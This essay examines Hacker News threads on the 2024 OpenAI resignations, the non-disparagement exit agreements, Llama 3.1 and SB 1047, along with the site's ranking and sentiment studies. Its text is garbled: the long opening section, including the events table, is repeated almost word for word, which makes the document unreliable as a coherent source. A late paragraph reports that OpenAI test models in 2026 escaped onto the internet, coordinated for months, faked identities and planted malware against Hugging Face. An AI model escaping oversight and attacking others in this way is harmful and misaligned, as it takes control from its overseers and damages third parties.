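# Hacker News on the OpenAI Departures, Open Weights and SB 1047, May to September 2024

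## Hacker News in 2024 and the events its users discussed

Hacker News is a website where programmers, startup founders and other technically minded people post links and argue about them. Paul Graham, a programmer and investor, started it in 2007 at Y Combinator, the firm he had co-founded to fund young startups. Each link has its own page of comments, called a thread. Between May and September 2024, some of the site's busiest threads were about artificial intelligence. Senior safety researchers left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A former employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, published a long forecast of machines smarter than people. Meta released the parameters of its largest language model for free, and California's legislature passed a bill to regulate the most expensive models, which the governor then vetoed. Users argued about all of these events, often within hours of the news. The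 way the site sorts, removes and hides posts affects what later readers can conclude from those arguments.

### How the site works

Anyone with an account can submit a link. Other users vote it up, and the total appears beside the title as points. Nobody can vote a story down. According to the Hacker News FAQ, the software ranks stories by dividing their points by a power of their age, so that roughly

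rank score = points / age^g

where the exponent g, known as gravity, sets how fast a story sinks. With g at 1.8, the value people usually quote for the site, a story twice as old as its neighbour needs about three and a half times the points to sit beside it. An outside analysis, *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), found that the software mostly recalculates a story's place when somebody votes for it. It also rechecks one random story from the top 50 every 30 seconds, so a story that has stopped collecting votes can hang on in the wrong place for many minutes.

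The FAQ says that ranking also depends on user flags, anti-abuse software, weights attached to particular accounts and websites, moderators' decisions, and software that demotes "overheated discussions". The best guide to the demotion software is an unofficial one, *A List of Hacker News's Undocumented Features and Behaviors* (minimaxir, 2018). Minimaxir is the username of Max Woolf, who has maintained the list for years. His rule of thumb is that a thread risks demotion once it has more comments than points. In May 2024, a thread on whether OpenAI had copied the actress Scarlett Johansson's voice had 552 points and 1,148 comments, which made it an obvious candidate for demotion by Woolf's rule, though he notes that moderators can overrule the software.

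Flags matter more for political subjects. A user with at least 31 karma (roughly, upvotes received minus downvotes) can flag a story as unsuitable. According to the moderator dang, each flag pushes the story down, and enough flags kill it, which closes it to comments and hides it from everyone who has not chosen to see dead posts. Other users can vouch for a dead post and bring it back. Woolf observes that technology stories with a hint of party politics tend to be killed by flags quickly. Threads about a state bill on AI can be killed this way, so those that survive may be calmer than the full set users tried to start.

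Big news arrives as a dozen submissions at once, and the FAQ says that moderators bury reposts of any story that has had significant attention in the past year or so. DeVault (2017), in *Analyzing HN moderation & censorship*, tracked the site from outside with his own tools and could detect stories that moderators had marked as duplicates. He also found stories that seemed to have been moved up or down the page by hand. Moderators often merge threads by moving comments from one submission into another on the same news. This keeps the discussion in one place, but a comment may then answer a different article from the one at the top of the page, and a thread's comment count may include comments from several submissions. Moderators can also change titles at any time.

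Readers cannot see the points on other people's comments. Graham hid comment points in 2011 and then asked users what they thought. In *Poll*, pg (2011) wrote that he wanted to stop people from trying "to score points off one another", and conceded that the change had drawbacks elsewhere. Users voted 2,376 to 1,772 to show the points, but they stayed hidden. Comments with more votes still tend to appear higher on the page, and a comment's text fades once its score drops below one. These hints are of little use in a stored copy of a page, where the fading is often gone and the order also depends on age and moderation. A reader can therefore count the comments on each side of an argument but cannot tell which side got more votes.

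### Y Combinator, Altman and the firing of November 2023

Y Combinator owns and pays for the site, and Sam Altman, whose conduct users debated in 2024, ran Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019 before he led OpenAI full time. He had also once overseen the site's moderation. In April 2014 he posted *An Update on HN Comments* (sama, 2014) under his username, sama, and reported to users on experiments meant to improve their comments, one of which was to have dang post feedback in the threads.

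It is hard to tell from outside whether that biases the threads. The FAQ describes the site's staff as editorially independent and lists three favours for Y Combinator: job advertisements, front-page slots for startup launches, and coloured usernames that let its founders recognise each other. It also says moderators interfere less when the topic is the firm or one of its startups. Woolf, who has no affiliation with the company, knew of no evidence that moderators kill critical stories about its startups. Harsh criticism of Altman does remain on the site. Bias is more likely to come from who comments, since founders who went through Y Combinator in his time may know him personally, and some commenters say they do.

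On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been candid with it. The Hacker News thread about the dismissal became the third most upvoted in the site's history, with 5,341 votes by the time soneca posted *Why is OpenAI firing Sam Altman such a big deal?* Traffic was so heavy that the moderator asked people to read in private browser windows to reduce the load on the server. Users disagreed about the board's motive. Some thought it was defending a nonprofit mission against Altman's commercial plans, while others thought inexperienced directors were wrecking a successful company.

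In a follow-up thread on three researchers who had quit after the firing, mirzap predicted that the board would go and Altman would return. Another user, andrewstuart, guaranteed that the board and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had sided with it, would "all be gone within a month". Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Sutskever lost his board seat but stayed at the company for another six months. By the time he left in May, at least some readers had been expecting it since November.

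### The events of May to September 2024

OpenAI (2024) announced Sutskever's departure on 14 May. Jan Leike, who led the company's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned within hours (Hetzner, 2024). On 17 May, Leike said publicly that OpenAI had prioritised "shiny products" over AI safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). The same day, the news site Vox revealed that departing staff had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or risk losing equity they had already earned. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the key passage on his weblog, and the daily digest Today in HN (2024) listed the Hacker News thread on the Vox report among the top stories for 18 May. OpenAI sent a memo releasing former employees from the agreements within a week, judging by the date on Best of AI's (2024) summary of a report by the broadcaster CNBC.

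The table lists these events alongside the later ones. Points and comment counts come from stored copies of the site, and a dash means no copy with a count was found.

| Date in 2024 | Event | Hacker News thread | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | OpenAI announces Sutskever's exit; Leike resigns within hours | "Ilya Sutskever to leave OpenAI" | 509 | 253 |
| 17 May | Leike explains his resignation; Vox reports on the exit agreements | "OpenAI departures: Why can't former employees talk?" | – | – |
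| By 24 May | OpenAI releases former staff from the agreements | – | – | – |
| 28 May | Helen Toner, a former director, gives her account of Altman's firing | "Ex-OpenAI board member reveals what led to Sam Altman's brief ousting" | 490 | 348 |
| 4 June | Aschenbrenner publishes "Situational Awareness" | – | – | – |
| 23 July | Meta releases Llama 3.1, with an essay by Mark Zuckerberg | "Open source AI is the path forward" | 2,360 | 934 |
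| 28 August | California's State Assembly passes SB 1047, the AI safety bill | – | – | – |
| 12 September | OpenAI releases a preview of o1, a model trained to reason before it answers | – | – | – |
| 29 September | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | – | – | – |

The May counts date from when the threads were still gathering votes, so they are minimums. The counts of 509 for Sutskever and 2,360 for Llama therefore don't reliably measure users' relative interest in the two.

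Vote counts are even less reliable for comparisons across years. In soneca's thread, somebody pointed out that the firing had drawn more votes than the death of Steve Jobs, which got 4,338 in 2011. A user called crazygringo then calculated that the average front-page story had 62.68 votes in the week Jobs died and 145.54 in the week of the firing. Adjusting for that 2.32-fold increase would put the Jobs thread at about 10,000 votes in 2023 terms.

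### Reading threads as evidence

Comment counts can also mislead. A long part of the follow-up thread of November 2023 has nothing to do with OpenAI. Someone objected to the phrase "less of a lift" as corporate jargon, others defended it, and soon two users were trying to write in Old English. The total includes all of those comments, along with every reply by the two or three people who keep arguing a point.

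A thread is much better evidence of how an argument went. In the same discussion, andrewstuart claimed that Microsoft must really be in charge of OpenAI, given how much it had paid. Others correctly answered that Microsoft had no seat on the board and that OpenAI's structure had never allowed it one. A few days later, andrewstuart came back with a Bloomberg report that Microsoft's chief executive was leading the talks on Altman's return. Microsoft had influence over OpenAI despite lacking formal control. The thread preserves both sides' arguments and evidence, with dates.

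Users can return to a thread this way for only two weeks, after which it closes to new comments. A discussion of OpenAI's exit agreements that began in mid-May could cover the company's retreat a week later, but nothing that came out in July. Confident statements that later proved wrong mostly remain uncorrected, and it is only fair to judge them by what commenters could have known when they wrote them.

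These comments can't be used to infer what programmers in general believed, because the commenters post under usernames and chose to take part, rather than being sampled from a known population. Most readers of a thread presumably write nothing. One user in soneca's thread guessed that most accounts with high karma have some affiliation with Y Combinator, which may be right. Even if every commenter in a thread opposed SB 1047, that would be weak evidence of what software engineers thought of the bill, and weaker evidence of what Californians thought.

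### Attempts to measure the mood

A few people have used software to score large numbers of posts instead of relying on impressions. In the broadest attempt, *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, Dubach (2026) ran 32,000 posts and 340,000 comments through sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive or negative in tone. The classifiers labeled nearly 65% of the posts negative. Negative posts averaged 35.6 points against 28 for all posts, which Dubach describes as a 27% premium. The gap between negative posts and the rest is wider, because the overall average includes the negative posts. If 65% of posts average 35.6 points, the remaining 35% must average about 14.

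Dubach acknowledges that his classifier may lean negative. He tried six models, three older and smaller ones and three large language models, and all of them showed the negative skew, though in different proportions, which is some reassurance. But the headline figures come from DistilBERT, which he chose because it takes little compute to run. The usual sentiment version of DistilBERT was trained on film reviews and has no neutral category. If he used that version, it had to label a dry technical correction either positive or negative. His "negative" category is also broad, covering criticism of a technology, doubt about an announcement and irritation with a programming interface, and he judges most of it substantive rather than abusive. The data cannot show whether negativity attracts votes or whether contentious subjects attract both negativity and votes.

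The other project is narrower and closer to the subject. *Sixteen year trends in AI doom on HN* (easygenes, 2026), made for April Fools' Day, used an AI model to score the top stories and their top comments back to 2010 for "disgruntled AI pessimism", with more than 300,000 judgments in all. By this measure, pessimism was at a record high in the spring of 2026 and had roughly doubled every year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If the scores are right, pessimism in the summer of 2024 was about a third of its 2026 level, which is a reason not to assume that the earlier threads share the site's present mood. But there are reasons to doubt the scores. easygenes built the project to test a feeling that the site had turned gloomy, describes it as part joke, and reports no check of the AI's scores against human ones. AI also fills far more of the front page than it did in 2022, and unless the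 scoring corrects for this, measured pessimism would rise even if the average comment about AI were no more pessimistic than before.

In *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions*, Meakpaiboonwattana, Tarntong and colleagues (2025) tested how well software could label sentiment on Hacker News. They collected 2,195 stories that linked to AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, along with 4,476 direct replies. Two of the researchers independently labelled 385 stories and 385 comments as positive, negative or neutral towards AI. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.72 for stories and 0.63 for comments, so they disagreed fairly often about what a comment meant even though they had written the labelling rules together. They then resolved their differences and tested four models against the agreed labels. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini,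 reached an F1 score of about 0.76, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. BERT, an older model of the same family as DistilBERT, scored 0.60 on comments. These scores are lower than users of the software might hope.

They also found, in contrast to Dubach, that reactions were neutral overall, with more positive ones than negative. I doubt the two results really conflict.

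## Hacker News in 2024 and the events its users discussed

Hacker News is a website where programmers, startup founders and other technical people post links and argue about them. Paul Graham, a programmer and investor, started it in 2007 at Y Combinator, a firm he had co-founded to fund young startups. Each link has its own page of comments, called a thread. Between May and September 2024, some of the site's busiest threads were about artificial intelligence. Senior safety researchers left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a long forecast of machines smarter than people. Meta gave away the parameters of its largest language model. California's legislature passed a bill to regulate the most expensive models, and the governor vetoed it. Users argued about all of these events, often within hours of the news. The site sorts, removes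 and hides posts, which affects what later readers can learn from those arguments.

### How the site works

Anyone with an account can submit a link. Other users vote it up, and the total appears beside the title as points. Nobody can vote a story down. According to the Hacker News FAQ, the software ranks stories by dividing their points by a power of their age, so that roughly

rank score = points / age^g

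where the exponent g, which programmers call gravity, sets how fast a story sinks. With g at 1.8, the value people usually quote for the site, a story twice as old as its neighbour needs about three and a half times the points to sit beside it. An outside analysis, *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), found that the software mostly recalculates a story's place when somebody votes for it. It also rechecks one random story from the top 50 every 30 seconds, so a story that has stopped collecting votes can hang on in the wrong place for many minutes.

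Besides the formula, the FAQ lists user flags, anti-abuse software, weights for particular accounts and websites, moderators' decisions, and software that demotes "overheated discussions". *A List of Hacker News's Undocumented Features and Behaviors* (minimaxir, 2018) is unofficial but is the best guide to how that software works. Max Woolf, who uses the name minimaxir, gives the rule of thumb that a thread risks demotion once it has more comments than points. In May 2024, a thread on whether OpenAI had copied the actress Scarlett Johansson's voice had 552 points and 1,148 comments. By Woolf's rule it was an obvious candidate for demotion, though he notes that moderators can overrule the software.

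Flags matter more for political subjects. A user with at least 31 karma (roughly, upvotes received minus downvotes) can flag a story as unsuitable. The moderator dang has explained that flags push a story down, and that enough of them kill it, which closes it to comments and hides it from everyone who has not chosen to see dead posts. Other users can vouch for a dead post and bring it back. Woolf observes that users' flags quickly kill most technology stories with a hint of party politics. Threads about a state bill on AI are exposed to the same flagging, so those that survive may be calmer than the full set users tried to start.

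Big news draws many submissions at once, and according to the FAQ, moderators bury reposts of any story that has had significant attention in the past year or so. *Analyzing HN moderation & censorship* (DeVault, 2017) describes tracking the site from outside with the author's own tools, which could detect stories that moderators had marked as duplicates. It also reports stories that moderators seemed to have moved up the page by hand. Moderators often merge threads by moving the comments from one submission into another on the same news. This keeps the discussion in one place, but a comment may then answer an article other than the one at the top of the page, and a thread's comment count can be the sum of several threads' counts. Moderators can also change titles at any time.

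Only the author of a comment can see its points. Graham hid them from everyone else in 2011, then polled users about the change. In *Poll*, posting as pg (2011), he explained that he wanted to stop people trying "to score points off one another", but conceded that the change had drawbacks. Users voted 2,376 to 1,772 to show the points, but they remain hidden. Other readers can get some idea of a comment's score from its position, since comments with more votes tend to sit higher, and from its text, which fades once the score drops below one. Neither hint is reliable in a stored copy of a page, where the fading is often lost and the order reflects age and moderation as well as votes. So a reader can count the comments on each side of an argument but cannot tell which side got more votes.

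### Y Combinator, Altman and the firing of November 2023

Y Combinator owns and funds Hacker News. Sam Altman, whose conduct users debated in 2024, ran Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019, before he led OpenAI full time. He also helped set the site's rules. *An Update on HN Comments*, which he posted in April 2014 under the username sama, described experiments to improve users' comments, including having dang post feedback in the threads (sama, 2014).

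It is hard to tell from outside whether that biases the threads. The FAQ describes the site's staff as editorially independent and lists three favours for Y Combinator: job advertisements, front-page slots for startup launches, and coloured usernames that let its founders recognise each other. It also promises that moderators interfere less when the topic is the firm or one of its startups. Woolf, who has no affiliation with the company, knew of no evidence that moderators kill critical stories about its startups. Bias is more likely to come from who takes part, since founders who went through Y Combinator in Altman's time may know him personally.

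On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been candid with it. The Hacker News thread about the dismissal became the third most upvoted in the site's history, with 5,341 votes around the time that soneca posted *Why is OpenAI firing Sam Altman such a big deal?* Traffic was so heavy that the moderator asked people to read in private browser windows to reduce the load on the server. Some users saw a board defending a nonprofit mission against Altman's commercial plans, while others saw inexperienced directors wrecking a successful company.

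They also made predictions. In a follow-up thread on three researchers who had quit after the firing, mirzap expected the board to leave and Altman to return. Another user, andrewstuart, guaranteed that the board and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had sided with it, would "all be gone within a month". Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Sutskever lost his board seat but stayed at the company for another six months. At least some readers had been waiting for him to leave since November.

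### The events of May to September 2024

OpenAI (2024) announced Sutskever's departure on 14 May. Jan Leike, who led the company's research on keeping AI systems under human control, resigned within hours (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*). On 17 May Leike gave his reasons in public, which Goldman and Kahn (2024) covered the same day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. That day the news site Vox also revealed that departing staff had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or risk losing equity they had already earned. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the key passage on his weblog, and Today in HN (2024), a daily digest, listed the thread on the subject among the top stories for 18 May. OpenAI released former employees from these agreements within a week, judging by the date on *OpenAI sends internal memo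 releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements* (Best of AI, 2024), a summary of a report by the broadcaster CNBC.

The table lists these events with the later ones. Points and comment counts come from stored copies of the site, and a dash means no copy with a count was found.

| Date in 2024 | Event | Hacker News thread | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | OpenAI announces Sutskever's exit; Leike resigns within hours | "Ilya Sutskever to leave OpenAI" | 509 | 253 |
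| 17 May | Leike explains his resignation; Vox reports on the exit agreements | "OpenAI departures: Why can't former employees talk?" | – | – |
| By 24 May | OpenAI releases former staff from the agreements | – | – | – |
| 28 May | Helen Toner, a former director, gives her account of Altman's firing | "Ex-OpenAI board member reveals what led to Sam Altman's brief ousting" | 490 | 348 |
| 4 June | Aschenbrenner publishes "Situational Awareness" | – | – | – |
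| 23 July | Meta releases Llama 3.1, with an essay by Mark Zuckerberg | "Open source AI is the path forward" | 2,360 | 934 |
| 28 August | California's State Assembly passes SB 1047, the AI safety bill | – | – | – |
| 12 September | OpenAI releases a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers | – | – | – |
| 29 September | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | – | – | – |

The May counts were recorded while the threads were still gathering votes, so they are minimums. The nearly fivefold gap between the counts for Sutskever (509) and Llama (2,360) is therefore not a reliable measure of how much more users cared about Llama.

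Vote counts are even less comparable across years. Soneca was struck that the firing drew more votes than the death of Steve Jobs, which got 4,338 in 2011. A user called crazygringo calculated that the average front-page story had 62.68 votes in the week Jobs died and 145.54 in the week of the firing. Adjusted for that 2.32-fold increase, the Jobs thread would have had about 10,000 votes in 2023.

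### Reading threads as evidence

Comment counts have problems too. A good part of the follow-up thread from November 2023 has nothing to do with OpenAI. One user objected to the phrase "less of a lift" as corporate jargon, others defended it, and soon two users were trying to write in Old English. The total includes all of those comments, along with every reply by the two or three people who keep arguing the same point.

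A thread is much better evidence of how an argument went. In the same discussion andrewstuart claimed that Microsoft must be in charge of OpenAI, given how much it had paid. Others answered that Microsoft had no seat on the board and that OpenAI's structure had never allowed it one, and they were right about the structure. A few days later andrewstuart came back with a Bloomberg report that Microsoft's chief executive was leading the talks on Altman's return. Microsoft had influence without formal control, and the thread preserves both sides of the disagreement in the order people posted them.

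Users can return to a thread this way for only two weeks, after which it closes to new comments. A discussion of OpenAI's exit agreements that began in mid-May could cover the company's retreat a week later, but nothing that came out in July. Confident statements that later proved wrong mostly remain uncorrected, and it is only fair to judge them by what people could have known when they wrote them.

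None of this shows what programmers in general believed. Commenters choose to take part, post under usernames, and are not a sample of any known population. Most readers of a thread presumably write nothing. One user in soneca's thread guessed, perhaps correctly, that most accounts with very high karma have some affiliation with Y Combinator. Even if every commenter in a thread opposed SB 1047, that would be weak evidence of what software engineers thought, and weaker still of what Californians thought.

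### Attempts to measure the mood

A few people have used software to score large numbers of posts instead of relying on impressions. In the broadest attempt, *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, Dubach (2026) ran 32,000 posts and 340,000 comments through sentiment classifiers, programs that label a text as positive or negative in tone. Nearly 65% of the posts came out negative. Negative posts averaged 35.6 points against 28 for all posts, which Dubach describes as a 27% premium. The gap between negative posts and the rest is wider than that, since the overall average includes the negative posts. If 65% of posts average 35.6 points, the remaining 35% must average about 14.

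Dubach acknowledges that the classifier may lean negative. He tried six models, three older and smaller ones and three large language models, and the skew persisted in all of them, though the proportions varied. This is somewhat reassuring, but the headline figures come from DistilBERT, which he chose because it runs efficiently. The usual sentiment version of DistilBERT was trained on film reviews and has no neutral category. If he used that version, it had to label a dry technical correction as either positive or negative. His "negative" category is also broad. It includes criticism of a technology, doubt about an announcement and irritation with a programming interface, and he judges most of it substantive rather than toxic. The data also cannot show whether negativity attracts votes or whether contentious subjects attract both negativity and votes.

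The other project is narrower and closer to the arguments of 2024. For April Fools' Day, easygenes (2026), in *Sixteen year trends in AI doom on HN*, had an AI model score the top stories and their top comments back to 2010 for "disgruntled AI pessimism", making more than 300,000 judgments. Pessimism was at a record high in the spring of 2026 and had been roughly doubling every year since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If the scores are accurate, pessimism in the summer of 2024 was about a third of its 2026 level, which is a reason not to assume that the earlier threads were as gloomy as the site is now. There are good reasons to doubt the scores, though. easygenes built the project partly to test a feeling that the site had turned gloomy, describes it as part joke, and reports no check of the AI's scores against human ones. AI also fills far more of the front page than it did in 2022, and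 unless the scoring corrects for this, measured pessimism would rise even if the average comment about AI were no more pessimistic than before.

Meakpaiboonwattana, Tarntong and colleagues (2025) did run such a check. For *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions*, they collected 2,195 Hacker News stories that linked to AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and 4,476 direct replies. Two of the researchers independently labelled 385 stories and 385 comments as positive, negative or neutral towards AI. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.72 for stories and 0.63 for comments. After the two discussed their differences, the team tested four models against the agreed labels. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, had an F1 score of about 0.76, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. BERT, the model that DistilBERT is a smaller copy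 of, scored 0.60 on comments. The two researchers had written the labelling rules together but still disagreed fairly often about what a comment meant, and even the best model mislabelled many comments.

Unlike Dubach, Meakpaiboonwattana's team also found more positive reactions than negative ones, though reactions were neutral overall. The two findings probably do not conflict. Dubach's models judged the tone of posts on every subject, while Meakpaiboonwattana's team judged attitudes to AI in threads where people were often showing off their own work. The team's collection also stops on 9 May 2024, five days before Sutskever left OpenAI. Tone is a poor guide to the quarrels that followed, because people who might otherwise disagree completely would both score as negative if one accused OpenAI of dropping safety for profit and the other dismissed its safety talk as marketing.

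## The OpenAI resignations and exit agreements: did they show a safety problem?

Sutskever's departure looked friendly. In the message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman called him a dear friend and said Sutskever had "something personally meaningful" to work on. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Fortune (2024) took Sutskever's statement as a hint that he was not leaving over safety. Leike at first gave no reason for leaving, posting only "I resigned".

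Sutskever and Leike had led the Superalignment team together. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, to find ways to "steer and control AI systems much smarter than us", and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years, according to a CNBC report that eDiscovery Today (2024) summarised. In a series of posts on 17 May, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until "we finally reached a breaking point". He wanted the company to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, and complained that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Goldman and Kahn also reported his complaint that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

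CNBC reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and was moving some of its members elsewhere in the company. Co-founder John Schulman took over from Leike, according to The Decoder.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise on computing power is hard to settle. A timeline on the forum LessWrong, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, cited a report by the news site TechCrunch that the company had often turned down the team's requests, which fits Leike's complaint. But the pledge covered four years and the team lasted about ten months, so until OpenAI disbanded the team, it could have argued that most of the computing power was still to come. After that, the argument works only if OpenAI meant to give the rest to the same research in other departments.

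### What a leaver had to sign

Kelsey Piper's Vox report of 17 May offered a reason why so few former employees had explained why they left. OpenAI paid much of its staff's compensation in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. The units vested over time, meaning that they belonged to the employee after a set period. Because OpenAI was a private company, employees could sell them only at tender offers, which were occasional sales organised by the company. Under the joining paperwork, anyone who left and did not sign a "general release" within 60 days would lose their units, including the vested ones.

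Few people gave that line much thought. In a general release, two sides usually just agree not to sue each other, so a new employee who read the contract closely could reasonably have expected nothing worse.

The document that arrived on departure went much further. It bound signers never to criticise OpenAI or admit that the agreement existed. In return, they kept the units they had already earned. They also had less time to sign than the 60 days suggested. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one leaver asked for another week to study them, an OpenAI representative replied that the company needed the signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

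Most people signed. When one person refused and found a lawyer, OpenAI made a different threat, that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would still own his units but might never be able to sell them. Futurism quoted OpenAI's first response, that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. That could be true even if OpenAI made the equity worthless by other means.

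The secrecy clause sustained the arrangement by barring leavers from warning former colleagues about the terms, so employees tended to discover them only when they left. According to a LessWrong post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the company had used this arrangement to stop hundreds of former employees from criticising it, while most others, including many current staff, did not know about it.

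Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the exit agreement when he left in April 2024. He estimated that the equity he was giving up made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. Because he hadn't signed, he could say in public that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership", which a signer could not. But the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still applied, so he could not give all the details behind that judgement.

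On 18 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity (taken it back after an employee had earned it) and would not do so from people who refused to sign. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduced his post. The memo sent to former staff by 24 May made the same promise, whether or not they had signed. When Altman posted, the deadline in the best-known case, Kokotajlo's, had not yet passed. Even if Kokotajlo left on 1 April and his 60 days began then, they would have run until 31 May. He had still made his decision believing that he would lose all of his vested equity.

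In the memo, OpenAI also told former staff that it would not enforce their existing promises not to criticise the company, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. On Slashdot, another discussion site for programmers, a commenter asked why the old wording had been there if, as OpenAI said, it did not reflect the company's values.

### A warning or a lost power struggle

The Hacker News argument about what the exits meant is best preserved in the 17 May thread "OpenAI's Long-Term AI Risk Team Has Disbanded". This section doesn't cover the site's comments on Sutskever's exit or on the two Vox reports because no stored copy of those comments turned up.

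Some commenters treated the exits as a warning from the people best placed to give one. One said both sides were very intelligent, but that one side stood to make a great deal of money while the other was begging people to see the danger, and compared them to oil companies and climate scientists. Another argued that closing the team looked bad on any interpretation, because OpenAI either did not believe its technology was as dangerous as it claimed or believed it and did not care.

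Lawfare made the same case in more detail. OpenAI could not reliably stop GPT-4, its best model at the time, from helping with hacking or bioterrorism. The model was mediocre at both, which was the only reason it did not threaten humanity. OpenAI and its rivals were racing to build more capable systems. The Superalignment team's job was to solve the control problem before one of those systems arrived, so closing the team early removed the people trying to solve it in time.

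A blog post by a software developer, *Sutskever and Leike Out at OpenAI* (2024), described the events as office politics in which "the safety folks lost the power struggle within the company". This reading has plenty of support. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman, and Altman had won. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI then replaced a mostly technical and academic board with people from technology and business. Sutskever stayed on the payroll but reportedly never came back to the office. On this account, his exit in May completed his defeat in November, and outsiders learned nothing new about AI from it.

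The resignations could reflect both a power struggle and a safety problem, since a power struggle can be about safety. By Leike's account, this one was about how much of the company's effort should go into safety, and if he was right, the side that wanted more safety work lost. The two readings are easier to separate in the case of Sutskever, who praised the company as he left and has never said that it was reckless. What he did next is some evidence of his motives. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence, a company named for its purpose, and Fortune (2024) noted that building safeguards into such systems had been one of his main missions at OpenAI. Leike went to Anthropic, a rival AI company. Both men kept working on safety, so their exits were probably about where they could do that work rather than whether it mattered.

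Other safety staff left too. Kokotajlo estimated that by August nearly half of the people who had once worked on the long-term risks of AI at OpenAI had left, Fortune (2024) reported. He is a critic and was counting from outside, and people leave for many reasons after a company dissolves their team. Still, one or two quarrels among OpenAI's leaders can't easily explain so many departures.

### Did the team's work matter?

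Many commenters in the Hacker News thread thought that OpenAI had lost little. One wrote that nobody who had watched ChatGPT ignore instructions and make things up could honestly believe it posed an existential threat any time soon. In this view, the team had been part of the marketing, and OpenAI was now big enough to stop pretending. Another commenter thought the goal of alignment was confused, since people disagree about what they want and nobody can align a machine with all of them at once. Someone else wondered whether the researchers had published anything. The team had released experiments in December 2023 on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one.

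Some commenters took the risks seriously but objected to having a separate safety team. One, who had managed fast-growing engineering organisations, argued that the people who build a product must also be responsible for its dangers. A separate group, this commenter said, either blocks everything or is ignored, as often happens with security and compliance departments. Another said that no car manufacturer would have one team to make the car go and a second to stop it killing the passengers. Others replied that somebody should have the authority to say no without thinking about revenue, and cited Boeing, where internal checks had failed under commercial pressure.

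The car comparison works for faults in an existing product but is weaker for Superalignment, which studied systems that nobody had built. A product team with customers and release dates has no obvious reason to spend a year on a problem that its current product does not have.

Later events count against the claim that there was nothing to worry about. A commenter in 2024 had joked that people who went looking for the bomb would find only a chatbot. In 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the models coordinated over months, faked identities and planted malware before anyone caught them. The Superalignment team might not have prevented the attack, since it studied how to supervise systems more intelligent than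 their supervisors and did not run OpenAI's test environments.

### What the executives knew

Someone could think all talk of dangerous AI was nonsense and still be appalled by the contracts. A company that asked the public to trust it with AGI had used its employees' earnings to stop them criticising it. One commenter in the May thread argued that, with such poor internal governance, there was no reason to believe anything else management said about its intentions. That argument depends on whether the terms were a policy or an accident.

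Altman presented the exit terms as an accident. "i did not know this was happening and i should have", he wrote on 18 May, adding that the company had been correcting the paperwork for about a month. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

On 22 May Vox published documents that made this hard to accept. The papers setting up the holding company for employees' equity contained the clause cancelling vested units after 60 days. Another clause let OpenAI reduce to zero the holdings of anyone it dismissed, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company". Altman had signed these papers on 10 April 2023. Kwon had signed a letter giving a departing employee 60 days to sign or lose the units, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement imposing silence. Quartz concluded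 that the documents suggested Altman did know.

That is a fair inference, but it isn't proof. Chief executives sign long legal documents they haven't read, and Altman may have done so here. This defence is much weaker for the company. OpenAI's staff were quoting the equity terms to departing employees that spring, and when one of them resisted, somebody made the threat about tender offers, which a forgotten clause does not explain. By Kwon's account, people at OpenAI had also known about the problem for about a month before Vox reported it, and former employees got their release only after the article appeared.

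Some of OpenAI's leaders have since testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The testimony by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, in *The blip* (2026) covers the events of November 2023 but not the contracts. Brockman recalled that the board removed him in an eight-minute call and gave him no reason.

### Could OpenAI have enforced the terms?

The resignations and exit agreements may not have shown a safety problem. In *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a lawyer argued that many departing employees could have kept both their units and their freedom to speak. A contract normally requires each side to give something, but OpenAI offered them only what they already owned, which probably doesn't meet that requirement. The joining paperwork also mentioned only a general release, so it probably didn't oblige anyone to accept a lifelong ban on criticism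 as well.

The lawyer, who was not licensed in California, cautioned that people who had already signed might be stuck. OpenAI could also have fixed the agreement by promising not to criticise the leaver in return, since the law doesn't require the two promises to be of equal value. California law gives employees some further protection when they disclose unlawful conduct at work, but a researcher who thinks a company spends too little on safety is usually not describing a crime.

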